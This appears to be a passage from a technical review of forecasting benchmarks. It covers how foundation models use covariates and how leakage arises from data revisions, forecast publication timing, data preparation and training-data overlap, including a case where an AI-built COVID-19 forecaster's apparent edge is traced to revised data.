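A foundation model has to accept any number of covariates without retraining. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and the t0 models do this with two kinds of attention. As Meyer and colleagues describe, t0 cuts every variable into patches of 32 time steps. Time-attention layers combine patches of the same variable, and variable-attention layers combine patches of different variables that cover the same steps. Information about a covariate, such as a promotion, can reach the sales forecast only through the variable-attention layers, which make up 8 of the 24 attention layers in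 the smaller model, t0-alpha.

This design risks leakage during training, when t0 forecasts from many origins in the same series at once, so the input also includes later sales. Because promotions are known in advance, the promotion patches can use both earlier and later patches. If they could also use sales, they could pass a later sales figure back to an earlier position, where the model is supposed to forecast it. Meyer and colleagues therefore let sales patches use promotions but not the reverse. The t0 models do not take static covariates.

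TabPFN-TS is built on TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic regression problems in table form. For forecasting, it treats each time step as a row, with calendar features and covariates as columns, and predicts the missing target values in future rows from the complete past rows. Shchur and colleagues gave it only known-future covariates, as its developers recommend.

If a foundation model has no covariate input, a forecaster can add a separate regression. For example, the forecaster can regress past sales on past promotions, subtract the estimated effect, forecast the remainder with the foundation model, and then add the estimated effect of the planned promotions. This resembles regression with ARIMA errors, except that the two parts are not estimated together. It takes little compute and leaves the foundation model unchanged, but a simple linear regression assumes that a promotion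 always adds the same amount to sales.

### The same model with and without covariates

Shchur and colleagues compared fev-bench with eight other general benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval, and found no task with covariates in any of them. Some earlier collections included M5 and Rossmann but discarded their promotions, prices and holidays. Of the 46 fev-bench tasks with covariates, 42 have covariates that change over time, and the other four have only static ones. In the benchmark's task list, 28 of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates concern energy or retail, so its results provide little evidence about covariates in other fields.

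To measure what covariates contribute, Shchur and colleagues ran the same models on the 42 tasks with and without covariates. On the benchmark's 35 multivariate tasks, they also tested forecasting several targets jointly, such as the readings from sensors on one electrical transformer. Meyer and colleagues later ran the covariate test on t0-alpha. The table gives skill scores for quantile forecasts.

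| Model | Added input | Tasks | Without | With | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | all changing covariates | 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | known-future covariates | 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha | known-future covariates, with any past-only ones | 30 | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
| t0-alpha | past-only covariates | 12 | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |
| Chronos-2 | other targets | 35 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1% |
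| Toto-1.0 | other targets | 35 | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1% |

The last column follows from the definition of the skill score, as one minus the ratio of the remaining errors. For Chronos-2 with covariates, this is

$$1-\frac{1-0.470}{1-0.409}\approx 0.10$$

Joint forecasting adds only the past values of the other targets, because their future values are also unknown. This probably explains much of why it helps so little, although the 35 tasks are not the same as the 42. Most general benchmarks have multivariate tasks but no covariates, so they test the kind of extra input that made less difference here.

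For t0-alpha, the gain was 6.3 points with known-future covariates (95% interval 2.2 to 10.9) and 2.7 points with past-only ones (1.0 to 4.2). The intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence that known-future covariates help more.

The gain from covariates also varies widely between tasks. On German day-ahead electricity prices, forecasts of load and of wind and solar generation cut t0-alpha's error by 51%. On daily Rossmann sales, promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%. Because the skill score averages logarithms of error ratios, these two tasks account for about 40% of the total gain over the 30 tasks. On the other 28, the average reduction in error was between 6% and 7%. The error rose on 11 of the 30 tasks, including one where it rose by 15%. On the weekly and monthly M5 data, eight covariates for prices, calendar events and food-stamp days changed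 the error by less than 2%.

### What the full ranking mixes

The effect of covariates on the ranking is clearest for TabPFN-TS and TiRex, which forecasts from the target's past alone.

| Model | All 100 tasks | The 42 tasks, using covariates where possible | The 42 tasks, target's past only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 47.0% | 40.9% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 42.5% | 34.1% |

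TiRex is 1.1 points ahead of TabPFN-TS in the full ranking. On the 42 tasks with covariates, it is 4.6 points ahead when neither model uses them and 3.8 points behind when TabPFN-TS does. The order in the full ranking therefore depends on the share of tasks with covariates, and no particular share is correct for forecasting in general. If each model's average score on each group of tasks stayed the same, the two would tie with about 55 covariate tasks out of 100 instead of 42.

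Chronos-2 leads in every column, so its first place doesn't depend on covariates. But on the 42 tasks, its lead over TiRex shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.2 without covariates, so they account for about three quarters of that lead.

Equal scores can also hide a difference. Meyer and colleagues report 42.2% for both t0-alpha and TimesFM-2.5 on all 100 tasks. On the 42 covariate tasks, t0-alpha scores 39.7% and TimesFM-2.5, which ignores covariates, scores 37.4%. TimesFM-2.5 must therefore be ahead on the other 58, by about 45% to 44%. (Both totals include substitute scores for tasks that overlap with the models' training data.)

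A paired run tests the same model with and without covariates, keeping its parameters, the forecast origins and the outcomes the same, so any difference in score comes from the covariates. A network that always had covariates in training can forecast worse without them, but this is less of a concern for foundation models. In t0-alpha's training, 60% to 90% of the series came from a mostly univariate pool, so forecasting without covariates was common.

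TiRex cannot use covariates, so a paired run cannot measure how much it would gain from them. Its successor, TiRex-2, can use covariates and scores 44.8% on the 42 tasks, but its developers also changed the rest of the model and its training, so a difference between the two models' scores cannot be attributed to covariates alone.

### Small gains: uninformative covariates or a weak model?

If covariates barely improve a forecast, they may contain little information, or the model may be bad at using them. It is rarely possible to tell which from real data. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) therefore built tasks in which the covariates determine the target exactly and are known over the horizon, in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*. A model that infers the relationship can forecast these tasks almost perfectly.

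In the simplest test, the covariate was the target itself, including its future values. In another, the target was calculated from three real series as the square root of road traffic, plus electricity use, minus the square of solar output. The table shows squared errors, scaled by each series' variation, for a 168-hour history and a 24-hour horizon.

| Task | Chronos-2 without | Chronos-2 with | TabPFN-TS without | TabPFN-TS with |
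|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target, electricity | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.042 |
| Copy of the target, solar | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Formula of three series | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.001 |

In all three rows, Chronos-2 is more accurate than TabPFN-TS without covariates and less accurate with them. On the solar data, Chronos-2's input included the values it had to forecast, but its error fell by only 30%. On the three-series formula, the covariates made Chronos-2 slightly less accurate at every history length tested. In the copy test, TabPFN-TS had the lower error in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and history length. But with only 24 hours of history, both models had large errors even when the covariate was a copy of the target.

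These tests favour TabPFN-TS, whose pretraining consisted of regression problems much like them. Real covariates seldom determine the target exactly, and the target's own past usually matters as well. Berthelier and colleagues checked this by adding a share $\phi$ of the previous value to the target:

$$Z_t=a+bX_t+cY_t^2+\phi Z_{t-1}$$

As $\phi$ rose from 0 to 0.8, Chronos-2 caught up with TabPFN-TS and then overtook it by a growing margin. This fits the fev-bench results, where TabPFN-TS gains more from covariates but Chronos-2 is more accurate overall. *The Arrow of Time*, a workshop paper on forecasting with models built for tables, likewise attributes these models' failures to their lack of a built-in treatment of time. Trends are one example. In *From Tables to Time* (2025), which introduced TabPFN-TS, covariates helped with most kinds of synthetic series but hardly at all with linear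 growth, because the model does not extrapolate beyond the range of values in its history.

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied past-only covariates that change before the target does. Their real-world example is the Delaware River, where a change in water level takes about 14 hours to travel the 100 miles between two gauges. Readings from the upstream gauge therefore show much of what will happen downstream over the next 14 hours, the same length as the forecast horizon. They compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they trained on the river data.

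| Model | MASE, downstream gauge only | MASE, with upstream gauge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |

The upstream readings clearly contain useful information, since adding them cut the error of DLinear, a small linear model, by a quarter. Testing only Chronos-2 with and without them would have understated their value, because its error fell by only 6%. The comparison between the models is not quite even, because DLinear could learn the 14-hour delay from its training history, while Chronos-2 had to infer it from its context window. But Chronos-2 can learn to use such covariates. Fine-tuning it on artificial series with a leading covariate lowered its error on those series by 17% to 24%, depending on the measure.

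Either cause could therefore explain t0-alpha's small gain from past-only covariates. The same is true of the results on GIFT-Eval, where Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that adding related series lowered Chronos-2's MASE from 0.81 to 0.77 and Toto's from 0.73 to 0.72, but left that of Moirai, another foundation model, at 0.93.

### Electricity prices

Electricity prices depend heavily on demand, fuel costs and the amount of solar power, so forecasting them is a natural test of how methods use covariates. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) forecasts hourly prices one day ahead throughout 2025, using load, solar generation, and gas and fuel prices as covariates. All four foundation models had the same context window of 2,048 hours. The statistical and neural models had three years of training data, and the methods designed for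 electricity prices had two, because they performed better with less data. The table shows mean absolute errors for some of the methods.

| Method | Past prices only | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.698 | 4.105 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.320 | 4.521 |
| Toto-1.0 | 4.960 | 4.935 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 4.972 | 4.982 |
| Automatic ARIMA | not tested | 4.638 |
| CING-LEAR (regression designed for electricity prices) | not tested | 4.202 |

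Covariates significantly reduced the error of Chronos-2, by 13%, and of TabPFN-TS, by 15%. Toto-1.0 and TimesFM-2.5 did not improve significantly. Shchur and colleagues list these two models as ignoring covariates, so Pan and Ezzat presumably had to supply them indirectly, for example through an attached regression. If so, making covariates available to such a model does not guarantee a benefit.

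On electricity prices, Chronos-2's error was 11% lower than ARIMA's when both had covariates. ARIMA with covariates was slightly more accurate than Chronos-2 without them, so someone who compared only those two runs might conclude that a classical method is better than a leading foundation model. A test that gave covariates to Chronos-2 but not to ARIMA would probably have overstated Chronos-2's advantage.

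ARIMA had a good average error but forecast very low prices very poorly. Its loss at the 1% quantile was 23.0, compared with 0.16 for Chronos-2 with covariates, so it would have been of little use to a trader worried about negative prices.

CING-LEAR's error came within 3% of Chronos-2's, and averaging the two forecasts gave a lower error (3.922) than either alone. Ezzat helped develop CING-LEAR, so the authors had more experience with this baseline than most users would. Its result still shows that a baseline can be strong when specialists build it around the right covariates.

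Covariates had mixed effects on older data from a 2014 forecasting competition. The ratings measure improvement over the competition's own benchmark. With covariates, TabPFN-TS rose from −9.0% to 62.8%, TimesFM-2.5 from 56.7% to 60.0%, and Chronos-2 from 61.2% to 62.8%, while Toto-1.0 fell from 63.5% to 62.3%. The ratings cover only 12 forecast days, so all of these changes except the one for TabPFN-TS are weak evidence.

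### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to publish two leaderboards, one for forecasts made from the target's past alone and one for forecasts made with covariates available. The first would give every method the same numbers, at least in the input files, while the second would meet the looser standard of equal access. TiRex could still enter the second, but it would be at a disadvantage because it cannot use the covariates. Submitters would have to declare their inputs. Two lists would be a reasonable compromise, since methods also differ in which covariates they accept. TabPFN-TS uses only known-future covariates and t0 takes no static ones, but a separate list for every combination of the three kinds would mean eight lists, each with few entries and its own winner.

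Running each model with and without covariates shows how much it gains from them as well as where it ranks. The run without covariates meets the strict standard, and the run with them meets the equal-access standard. The second run takes little extra time for zero-shot models. Chronos-2 needs less than a second per 100 series on fev-bench, and the 58 tasks with no time-varying covariates need no second run. Networks trained for each task take far longer, because a fair second run means training them again without the covariates. The TFT already takes about 14 minutes per 100 series for a single run. Organisers should report the number of tasks that improved as well as the average gain, since a few tasks can account for much of that average.

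Neither remedy shows whether a foundation model does better than what a company would otherwise run. For that, a benchmark needs baselines that use covariates, such as regression with ARIMA errors or tuned trees. Including them brings the comparison closer to ordinary use, because a utility with weather forecasts would be unlikely to leave them out of its own model. It also makes access to information more equal. On fev-bench, as Obermeier and colleagues noted, the tree and neural baselines got no covariates. The main drawback is the labour of choosing lags and transformations for each dataset, since a careless choice produces a weak baseline. Computing time is also a problem. Shchur and colleagues limited ARIMA to the last 1,000 values, about six weeks of hourly data, but it still exceeded the six-hour limit on four tasks, and adding covariates would make it slower.

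A placebo covariate can show whether a gain comes from the information in the covariate. The researcher breaks the covariate's connection to the target, for example by shuffling its values in time, and runs the model again. Meyer and colleagues did this for t0-alpha on German electricity prices. When they shifted the load and generation forecasts by 16 hours, the error roughly doubled, so the model relied on matching the right hours. But shuffled covariates still gave a lower error than no covariates.

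Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the general level of load and generation, which shuffling preserves. That is possible, but the shuffled values came from the whole context and horizon, so they contained almost nothing specific to the day being forecast. Part of the 51% gain may come from the model behaving differently when it has extra inputs. If a model's error is 10 without covariates, 9 with shuffled ones and 5 with real ones, the timing of the covariates accounts for 4 points of the 5-point reduction.

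The placebo has to suit the data. Shifting electricity load by exactly 24 hours preserves its daily cycle, so the shifted series is still informative, while shuffling destroys the cycle and any other pattern over time. Another possible placebo is the covariate of an unrelated series. Each placebo needs several runs, because a single shuffle can improve accuracy by chance. The test doesn't rank methods, so it serves none of the three standards directly, but it checks whether a gain reported under equal access is due to information. It can also show that a model cannot ignore useless inputs, if the model loses accuracy when given a meaningless covariate. This may have happened to t0-alpha on some of the 11 tasks where it got worse.

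## Data published or revised after the forecast date

Forecasts of load and generation helped t0-alpha predict German electricity prices, but a trader could have used those forecasts only if they were published before the auction closed. A table of past values rarely shows when each value was published or whether it was later revised. Rolling-origin evaluation, which hides every row after the forecast origin, therefore doesn't always reproduce what a forecaster knew on that date.

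### Three dates for every value

Suppose the shop from the earlier example has a branch that reports late. On 31 December the shop's table shows December sales of 138. The branch's report arrives on 10 January, and the manager changes the figure to 146. A researcher who downloads the table in March and keeps only the data up to 31 December gets 146, which nobody knew on that date.

Economists call the data as they stood on a particular date a vintage. Let $y_t^{(v)}$ be the value for period $t$ in vintage $v$, and let $d$ be the number of periods by which publication lags behind. A forecaster at origin $T$ had

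$$y_1^{(T)},\,y_2^{(T)},\,\dots,\,y_{T-d}^{(T)}$$

whereas a table downloaded at a later date $V$ and cut at $T$ contains

$$y_1^{(V)},\,y_2^{(V)},\,\dots,\,y_T^{(V)}$$

The downloaded table has $d$ values that had not been published by the forecast date, and revisions may have changed the rest. Clark and McCracken point out that a forecaster's data for many economic variables form a triangular array, because each vintage is longer than the one before and can have different values for earlier periods.

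Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, reconstructed the US data available to economists in the middle of each quarter from November 1965 onwards. The August 1968 vintage, for example, ends with the second quarter of 1968. Collecting the data took eight years, partly because old publications did not always include the release dates of revisions.

Some revisions were large. In the data available in November 1995, business investment grew by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s. By August 1999, the government had revised that figure to 2.7%, largely because it had changed how it adjusts for prices.

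To test whether data revisions affect forecast accuracy, Croushore and Stark predicted output growth over the next four quarters with a simple autoregression, re-estimated every quarter. They ran it once on the vintage available at each origin and once on the revised data of 1999. The root mean squared error was 2.38 with the original vintages and 2.40 with the revised data, so using revised data didn't improve accuracy overall. One explanation they offer is that the model's errors were so large that the revisions hardly mattered. Over separate five-year periods, the root mean squared errors of the two runs differed by up to about 0.2.

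This result does not extend to every model. Croushore and Stark cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch, in which an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse with the data available at the time than with revised data. Stark and Croushore warn in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002) that forecast errors can be "deceptively lower" on the latest data. They recommend using real-time data whenever a new model is compared with forecasts that people issued at the time.

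The outcomes used for scoring also have vintages. When Croushore and Stark scored the autoregression against figures published one year after the forecast period instead of the 1999 vintage, its real-time error rose from 2.38 to 2.67, so the choice of outcome data mattered far more than the choice of input data. Scoring against revised outcomes is not leakage, because the forecaster never sees them, but every method needs to be scored against the same ones. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reports that epidemiological forecasts are usually trained on the data available at the time and scored against corrected data.

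Even the vintage available on the forecast date mixes older values that have been revised several times with recent ones that are newly published. A model is therefore fitted mostly to revised values but has to forecast from unrevised ones. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, mentions the remedy of fitting the model to past values as they were first published.

### An AI-written COVID-19 forecaster

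Revisions can make a method look better than it is when it uses revised data and is compared with forecasts made live, before the revisions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a hub to which dozens of teams send weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The hub combines these forecasts into an ensemble, which has long been the main benchmark for other methods. Forecasts are scored by the weighted interval score, a form of average quantile loss over 23 quantiles. Lower scores are better.

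*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. For each forecasting period of the 2024–25 season, ERA optimised and selected a forecasting model using the preceding six weeks. The resulting forecasts scored 26 on average, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble.

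Aygün and colleagues rolled the forecast origins forward properly, but they used the data available on 1 May 2025. The ensemble's members had used the numbers published each week, many of which changed later as late reports arrived or hospitals reclassified cases. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored these differences.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts and sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last available value later changed. The relative error is ERA's average score divided by the ensemble's.

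| Later change in the last value | Share of cases | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the last value had barely been revised, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. ERA's 11% overall advantage came mostly from cases with large revisions. The nine largest revisions make up 0.6% of the cases but account for 20% of the total gap. In those nine, the ensemble's average score was 189 and ERA's was 88, because the ensemble's members had started from misleading numbers that ERA was never given. 28% of the gap comes from 28 December 2024, which falls in the holiday period, when reporting is especially unreliable.

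Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The pattern is strong evidence for this, though it is a little less clear than the first and last rows suggest. ERA is still 6% ahead over all cases with a change of up to 10%, but only 2% ahead over the cases where the last value changed by at most 10 admissions. Small revisions also leak some information, so the remaining lead is not proof of skill. However, weeks with large revisions may be hard to forecast for other reasons, and a better model could gain more in them. Bracher and Funk did not run ERA again on each week's original data, which would test this directly. They still consider it impressive that an automated system matched the ensemble.

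A revised version of ERA has since competed in live forecasting. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe submitting forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) during the 2025–26 season, and report that their ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles. No forecaster had access to future revisions, so this kind of leakage could not occur. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* lists Google's influenza model among that week's contributors.

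Bracher and Funk accept this result and say that the system topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. In April, Google Research (2026) described the system's position more cautiously as "at or near the top" for influenza and COVID-19. RSV had no public leaderboard, so the claim for that disease rested on internal analyses. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the two public leaderboards, is also a consultant on the project and co-wrote the paper.

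The live result shows that the newer system is good, but it doesn't confirm the 11% gain. The newer system averages several models instead of selecting one, and relative accuracy varies a lot between seasons.

Covariates can also be revised after publication. *Back2Future* (2021) reports significant revisions in the digital signals that forecasters use to predict COVID-19, so if a benchmark restores only the target's history to the version available on the forecast date, its covariates would still contain later revisions.

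### Which weather forecast did the trader have?

Forecasts used as covariates have publication dates too. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, studied a commercial archive of forecasts for British wind power, solar power and electricity demand. The vendor derives these forecasts from weather models, and they can be used as inputs to price forecasts. Alfalah looked at the day-ahead auction, which closes at 09:50 UK time, and an intraday auction, which closes at 17:30. Both are held the day before delivery.

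Each forecast run has an issue time, when the weather model starts, and a publication time, when clients first receive the results. It also has a finalisation time, when its values stop changing. Publication typically comes three to seven hours after issue, and finalisation up to 2.7 hours after publication. The archive labels runs by issue time and keeps only their final values.

A researcher rebuilding the past has to choose one run for each auction. Alfalah compares three rules:

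1. The naive rule takes the latest run issued before the auction closes.
2. The publication rule takes the latest run published before the auction closes, less any time the trader needs to act on it.
3. The finalisation rule takes the latest run whose values had stopped changing by then.

For the day-ahead auction in summer, 09:50 UK time is 08:50 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The table shows the typical timing, in UTC, of runs from ICON, a German weather model, and GFS, an American one.

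| | ICON | GFS |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 run published | 08:46 | 09:33 |
| 06:00 run final | 09:40 | 11:13 |
| Naive rule selects | 06:00 run | 06:00 run |
| Publication rule selects | 06:00 run | 00:00 run |
| Publication rule with 15 minutes to act selects | 00:00 run | 00:00 run |
| Finalisation rule selects | 00:00 run | 00:00 run |

For GFS, the naive rule uses a forecast that reached traders 43 minutes after the auction closed. For ICON, traders had the 06:00 run four minutes before the auction closed, but the stored values date from 50 minutes after it closed. Only the finalisation rule guarantees that a trader could have seen the stored values. But it can be too strict, because it rejects a whole run even if the values for the delivery day were already final.

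Alfalah applied these rules to 128,656 runs from ten weather-model configurations, covering 2022 to 2026. For six of the ten, the naive rule selected an unpublished run on more than 99% of days at one or both auctions.

The risk of using an unpublished run also changes with the season. For GFS at the day-ahead auction, the naive rule selected an unpublished run on 0.6% of winter days but 99.8% of summer days. British clocks move forward in summer while the weather models stay on UTC, so the auction closes an hour earlier relative to the runs. A researcher who checked only winter days would find almost no errors. Selecting runs by publication time doesn't fix the problem if the researcher forgets the clock change. With the closing time fixed at 09:50 UTC, the publication rule still selected an unpublished GFS run on 98.9% of summer days.

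The publication delay can also change over time, so a researcher cannot measure it once and rely on it. The 06:00 run of the ICON weather model took 2.68 hours to appear in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. It used to reach traders just before the summer day-ahead auction closed, but in 2026 it almost always arrived too late.

#### The effect on accuracy

To see how much the wrong run improves the inputs, Alfalah compared the runs chosen by the naive and finalisation rules with the actual generation and demand. The apparent gain is

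$$G=\frac{\text{error under the finalisation rule}-\text{error under the naive rule}}{\text{error under the finalisation rule}}$$

with both errors averaged over the days from January 2024 to May 2026. These are some of the results.

| Forecast | Auction | Gain, all days | Gain, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, ECMWF (European centre) | day-ahead | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Wind, ICON | day-ahead | 0.0% | −0.2% |
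| Demand, ICON | day-ahead | 13.5% | 24.2% |
| Demand, GFS | day-ahead | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Demand, GFS | intraday | −4.6% | −8.6% |

The effect therefore ranges from −9% to +24%, and the inadmissible choice sometimes makes the inputs worse. For wind, newer runs are generally more accurate. For demand, a run that is a day older is only 1.5% to 3% less accurate, and the hour of issue matters much more. GFS demand forecasts had an average error of 751 megawatts when issued at 06:00, 787 at 12:00, 851 at 18:00 and 920 at 00:00.

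For the day-ahead auction, the naive rule happens to select the best run of the day, while the finalisation rule selects the worst. For the intraday auction in summer, the naive rule selects the 12:00 run, which is published but not final, and the finalisation rule selects the earlier, more accurate 06:00 run. Alfalah suspects a step in the vendor's processing, because all three weather models show the same daily pattern, but did not establish the cause.

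These figures measure the accuracy of the inputs. Alfalah did not feed the inputs into price models, so their effect on a ranking of forecasting methods is unknown. The percentages also come from only one vendor and one market, although any archive that labels runs by issue time could lead to the same mistake.

The original values for past generation and demand are harder to recover than forecast runs, because the archive overwrites them and can't supply the earlier version. Alfalah downloaded the same series in June and October 2026 and found that the wind generation values for each of the 32 days before the first download had changed, with a median change of 0.9%.

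### Recorded weather in place of forecast weather

Many studies avoid choosing a weather forecast run by using the weather that actually occurred over the forecast horizon as covariates. They often take it from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining a weather model with observations, including observations from the days being forecast.

Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, compared weather forecasts with reanalysis data as inputs for predicting power outages in US counties. With three wind variables taken from forecasts, their model scored 0.0463 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. With the same variables from a reanalysis, it scored 0.0530, about 14% more. Both scores are low and close to the 0.047 that each county's historical outage rate achieves, so the 14% is a small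 absolute difference, but it was statistically significant.

R²Energy, a 2026 renewable energy benchmark, replaces weather forecasts with reanalysis data, which would not have been available on the forecast date. Alfalah considers this appropriate for comparing models because they all get the same data, but the models could still rank differently with real forecasts.

For example, suppose electricity demand rises by one unit for each degree the temperature differs from normal. These deviations have a variance of 3, and demand also contains unpredictable noise with a variance of 9. Temperature forecasts have errors with a variance of 4, unrelated to the deviations. The table gives the mean squared errors of method A, which uses temperature, and method B, which ignores it.

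| Method | Tested with recorded temperature | Tested with forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained on recorded temperature | 9 | 13 |
| A, trained on forecast temperature | not tested | 10.7 |
| B | 12 | 12 |

With recorded temperature, method A's only error comes from the noise, which contributes 9. With forecast temperature, errors in the temperature forecast add 4, so A's total error is 13. Method B misses the temperature effect in both cases, which adds 3 to the noise, so its total error is 12. A benchmark with recorded temperature would therefore rank A first, although B is more accurate in use, when only forecast temperature is available.

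The second row shows that A isn't a bad method. If it trains on past temperature forecasts, it learns to respond to only 3/7 of a forecast deviation, and its error falls to 9 + 12/7, or about 10.7. A fair test with forecast covariates therefore needs past forecasts for the training period as well as the test period, but these are usually harder to obtain than past weather records.

Benchmark software may label a column "known in the future" whether it holds a plan, a forecast or a recorded outcome, so users have to look up where the numbers came from. For example, the open electricity price benchmark that Lago and colleagues published in 2021 supplies day-ahead forecasts of load and generation. Alfalah notes that the benchmark's protocol does not cover when those forecasts became available relative to the auction. The table applies this check to several datasets.

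| Dataset | Values supplied for the horizon | Available at the forecast origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Rossmann sales | promotions, holidays, opening days | yes, if the shop kept to its plans |
| M5 sales | selling prices | only if the retailer had already set them |
| Lago and colleagues' electricity prices | forecasts of load and generation | probably, but the protocol doesn't check the timing |
| FETS energy data | weather forecasts at least nine hours old | yes, with normal publication delays |
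| R²Energy | reanalysis weather | no |

The nine-hour rule in FETS looks safe, because all ten configurations in Alfalah's archive finalised at least 95% of their timed runs within 8.3 hours of issue. The two retail datasets are in doubt because the shops' plans may have changed. A table compiled afterwards would record an emergency closure or a last-minute discount as if the shop had known about it in advance.

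Even when a benchmark uses reanalysis data only up to the forecast origin, the data can include values that had not yet been published. Golkar and colleagues point out that ERA5-Land, the reanalysis they used for soil and snow conditions, is published several days after the dates it covers. A forecaster working live would have had to use older values.

### Leakage through data preparation

A researcher can also introduce later information while cleaning the data, even if every raw value was available on time. Suppose the shop has lost its sales figure for December of year 2. November sales were 114 and sales in the following January were 121. The researcher fills the gap with the midpoint,

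$$\frac{114+121}{2}=117.5$$

and only then cuts the series at December to forecast January. A method that continues the line from November to December predicts

$$117.5+(117.5-114)=121$$

which is exactly right, because the filled value already contained the answer. The seasonal naive forecast copies last January's 106 and gains nothing. The leak therefore favours methods that follow recent changes, and it would distort a ranking even though both methods received the same table. Repeating November's 114 would fill the gap without using January. Golkar and colleagues left gaps in the outage record unfilled and excluded those periods, 46% of the total, because filling them would have invented outages or periods without any.

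Scaling can leak future data in the same way. Golkar and colleagues considered dividing each county's outages by the largest outage in its record to make large and small counties comparable. For many counties, the largest outage fell in 2024, the test year, so the scaled training data would have depended on test data. They divided by the number of housing units from an earlier census survey instead. Decomposing the whole series before splitting it into training and test data also leaks future data, as in the random-walk experiment by Hewamalage and colleagues.

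This mistake is even easier to make when joining two tables. Wet soil makes trees more likely to fall on power lines, so rainfall over the previous 72 hours may help predict outages. If the researcher matches rainfall to outages by date, those 72 hours end when the outage occurs, not when the forecast is made. For a forecast made 120 hours ahead, all 72 hours of rainfall then come after the forecast.

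Golkar and colleagues deliberately introduced this error to measure its effect. They trained a model only on land-surface variables, such as rainfall, soil moisture, snow and tree cover, and matched these variables to outages in both ways. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Forecast made | Matched to the time of the outage | Matched to the time of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
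| 24 hours ahead | 0.0775 | 0.0452 |
| 120 hours ahead | 0.0779 | 0.0369 |

Correcting the match lowers the score by 42% at 24 hours and 53% at 120 hours. At 120 hours, a model using only weather forecasts scored 0.0625. Before the correction, land-surface conditions appeared more useful than weather forecasts at that horizon, but they were actually less useful. The corrected scores are also below 0.047, the score from using each county's historical outage rate.

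Researchers can find such variables before training a model with a simple check, which Golkar and colleagues used. For each variable, they calculated the correlation between its value when the forecast is issued and its value at the time being forecast. Over 120 hours, the correlation was 0.926 for soil moisture, which changes slowly, so matching it to the wrong time does limited damage. For 72-hour rainfall, the correlation was 0.053, so the wrongly matched variable consisted almost entirely of information the forecaster could not have had.

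## Test data in the training of pretrained models

A researcher can find a wrongly dated rainfall value by comparing dates in a table, but a pretrained model's parameters contain no dates to compare. A benchmark can hide the values for 2020 from the model's input, but if developers trained the model in 2025 on public archives containing those values, the benchmark cannot remove their effect on its parameters.

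### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish two forms of leakage. In direct leakage, the training data included the test series itself, while in indirect leakage it included related series that cover the test period. For example, a model might be tested on forecasting the S&P 500, the US stock index, from December 2019. Leakage would be direct if the model had been trained on the S&P 500 for 2020, and indirect if it had been trained on the German DAX index for 2020, because both markets fell in the same weeks of the pandemic.

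Splitting the series by date prevents both problems for a local model, and applying a single calendar cutoff to all series and retraining the model prevents them for a global one. A foundation model's developers, however, chose its training data before the organiser chose the forecast origins, and retraining the model for every origin would cost far too much.

Shchur and colleagues separate two cases of direct leakage. The model may have trained on the test values themselves, or only on the earlier part of the series. In the second case the forecast is no longer zero-shot, but the model has learned nothing from data after the forecast origin, and a network trained for the task would use the same data. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites Moirai 2, whose developers trained it partly on GIFT-Eval's training data and describe this as free of leakage.

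### Few datasets that no model has trained on

To find out how common direct leakage could be, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the 401 datasets used to train or test 22 foundation models published up to January 2026. They recorded whether each team had used a dataset for pretraining, for fine-tuning and testing on separate periods, or only for zero-shot testing. Every team had chosen a different combination. Only about 24 of the datasets (6%) had not been used to train or fine-tune any of the models, so only those could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22.

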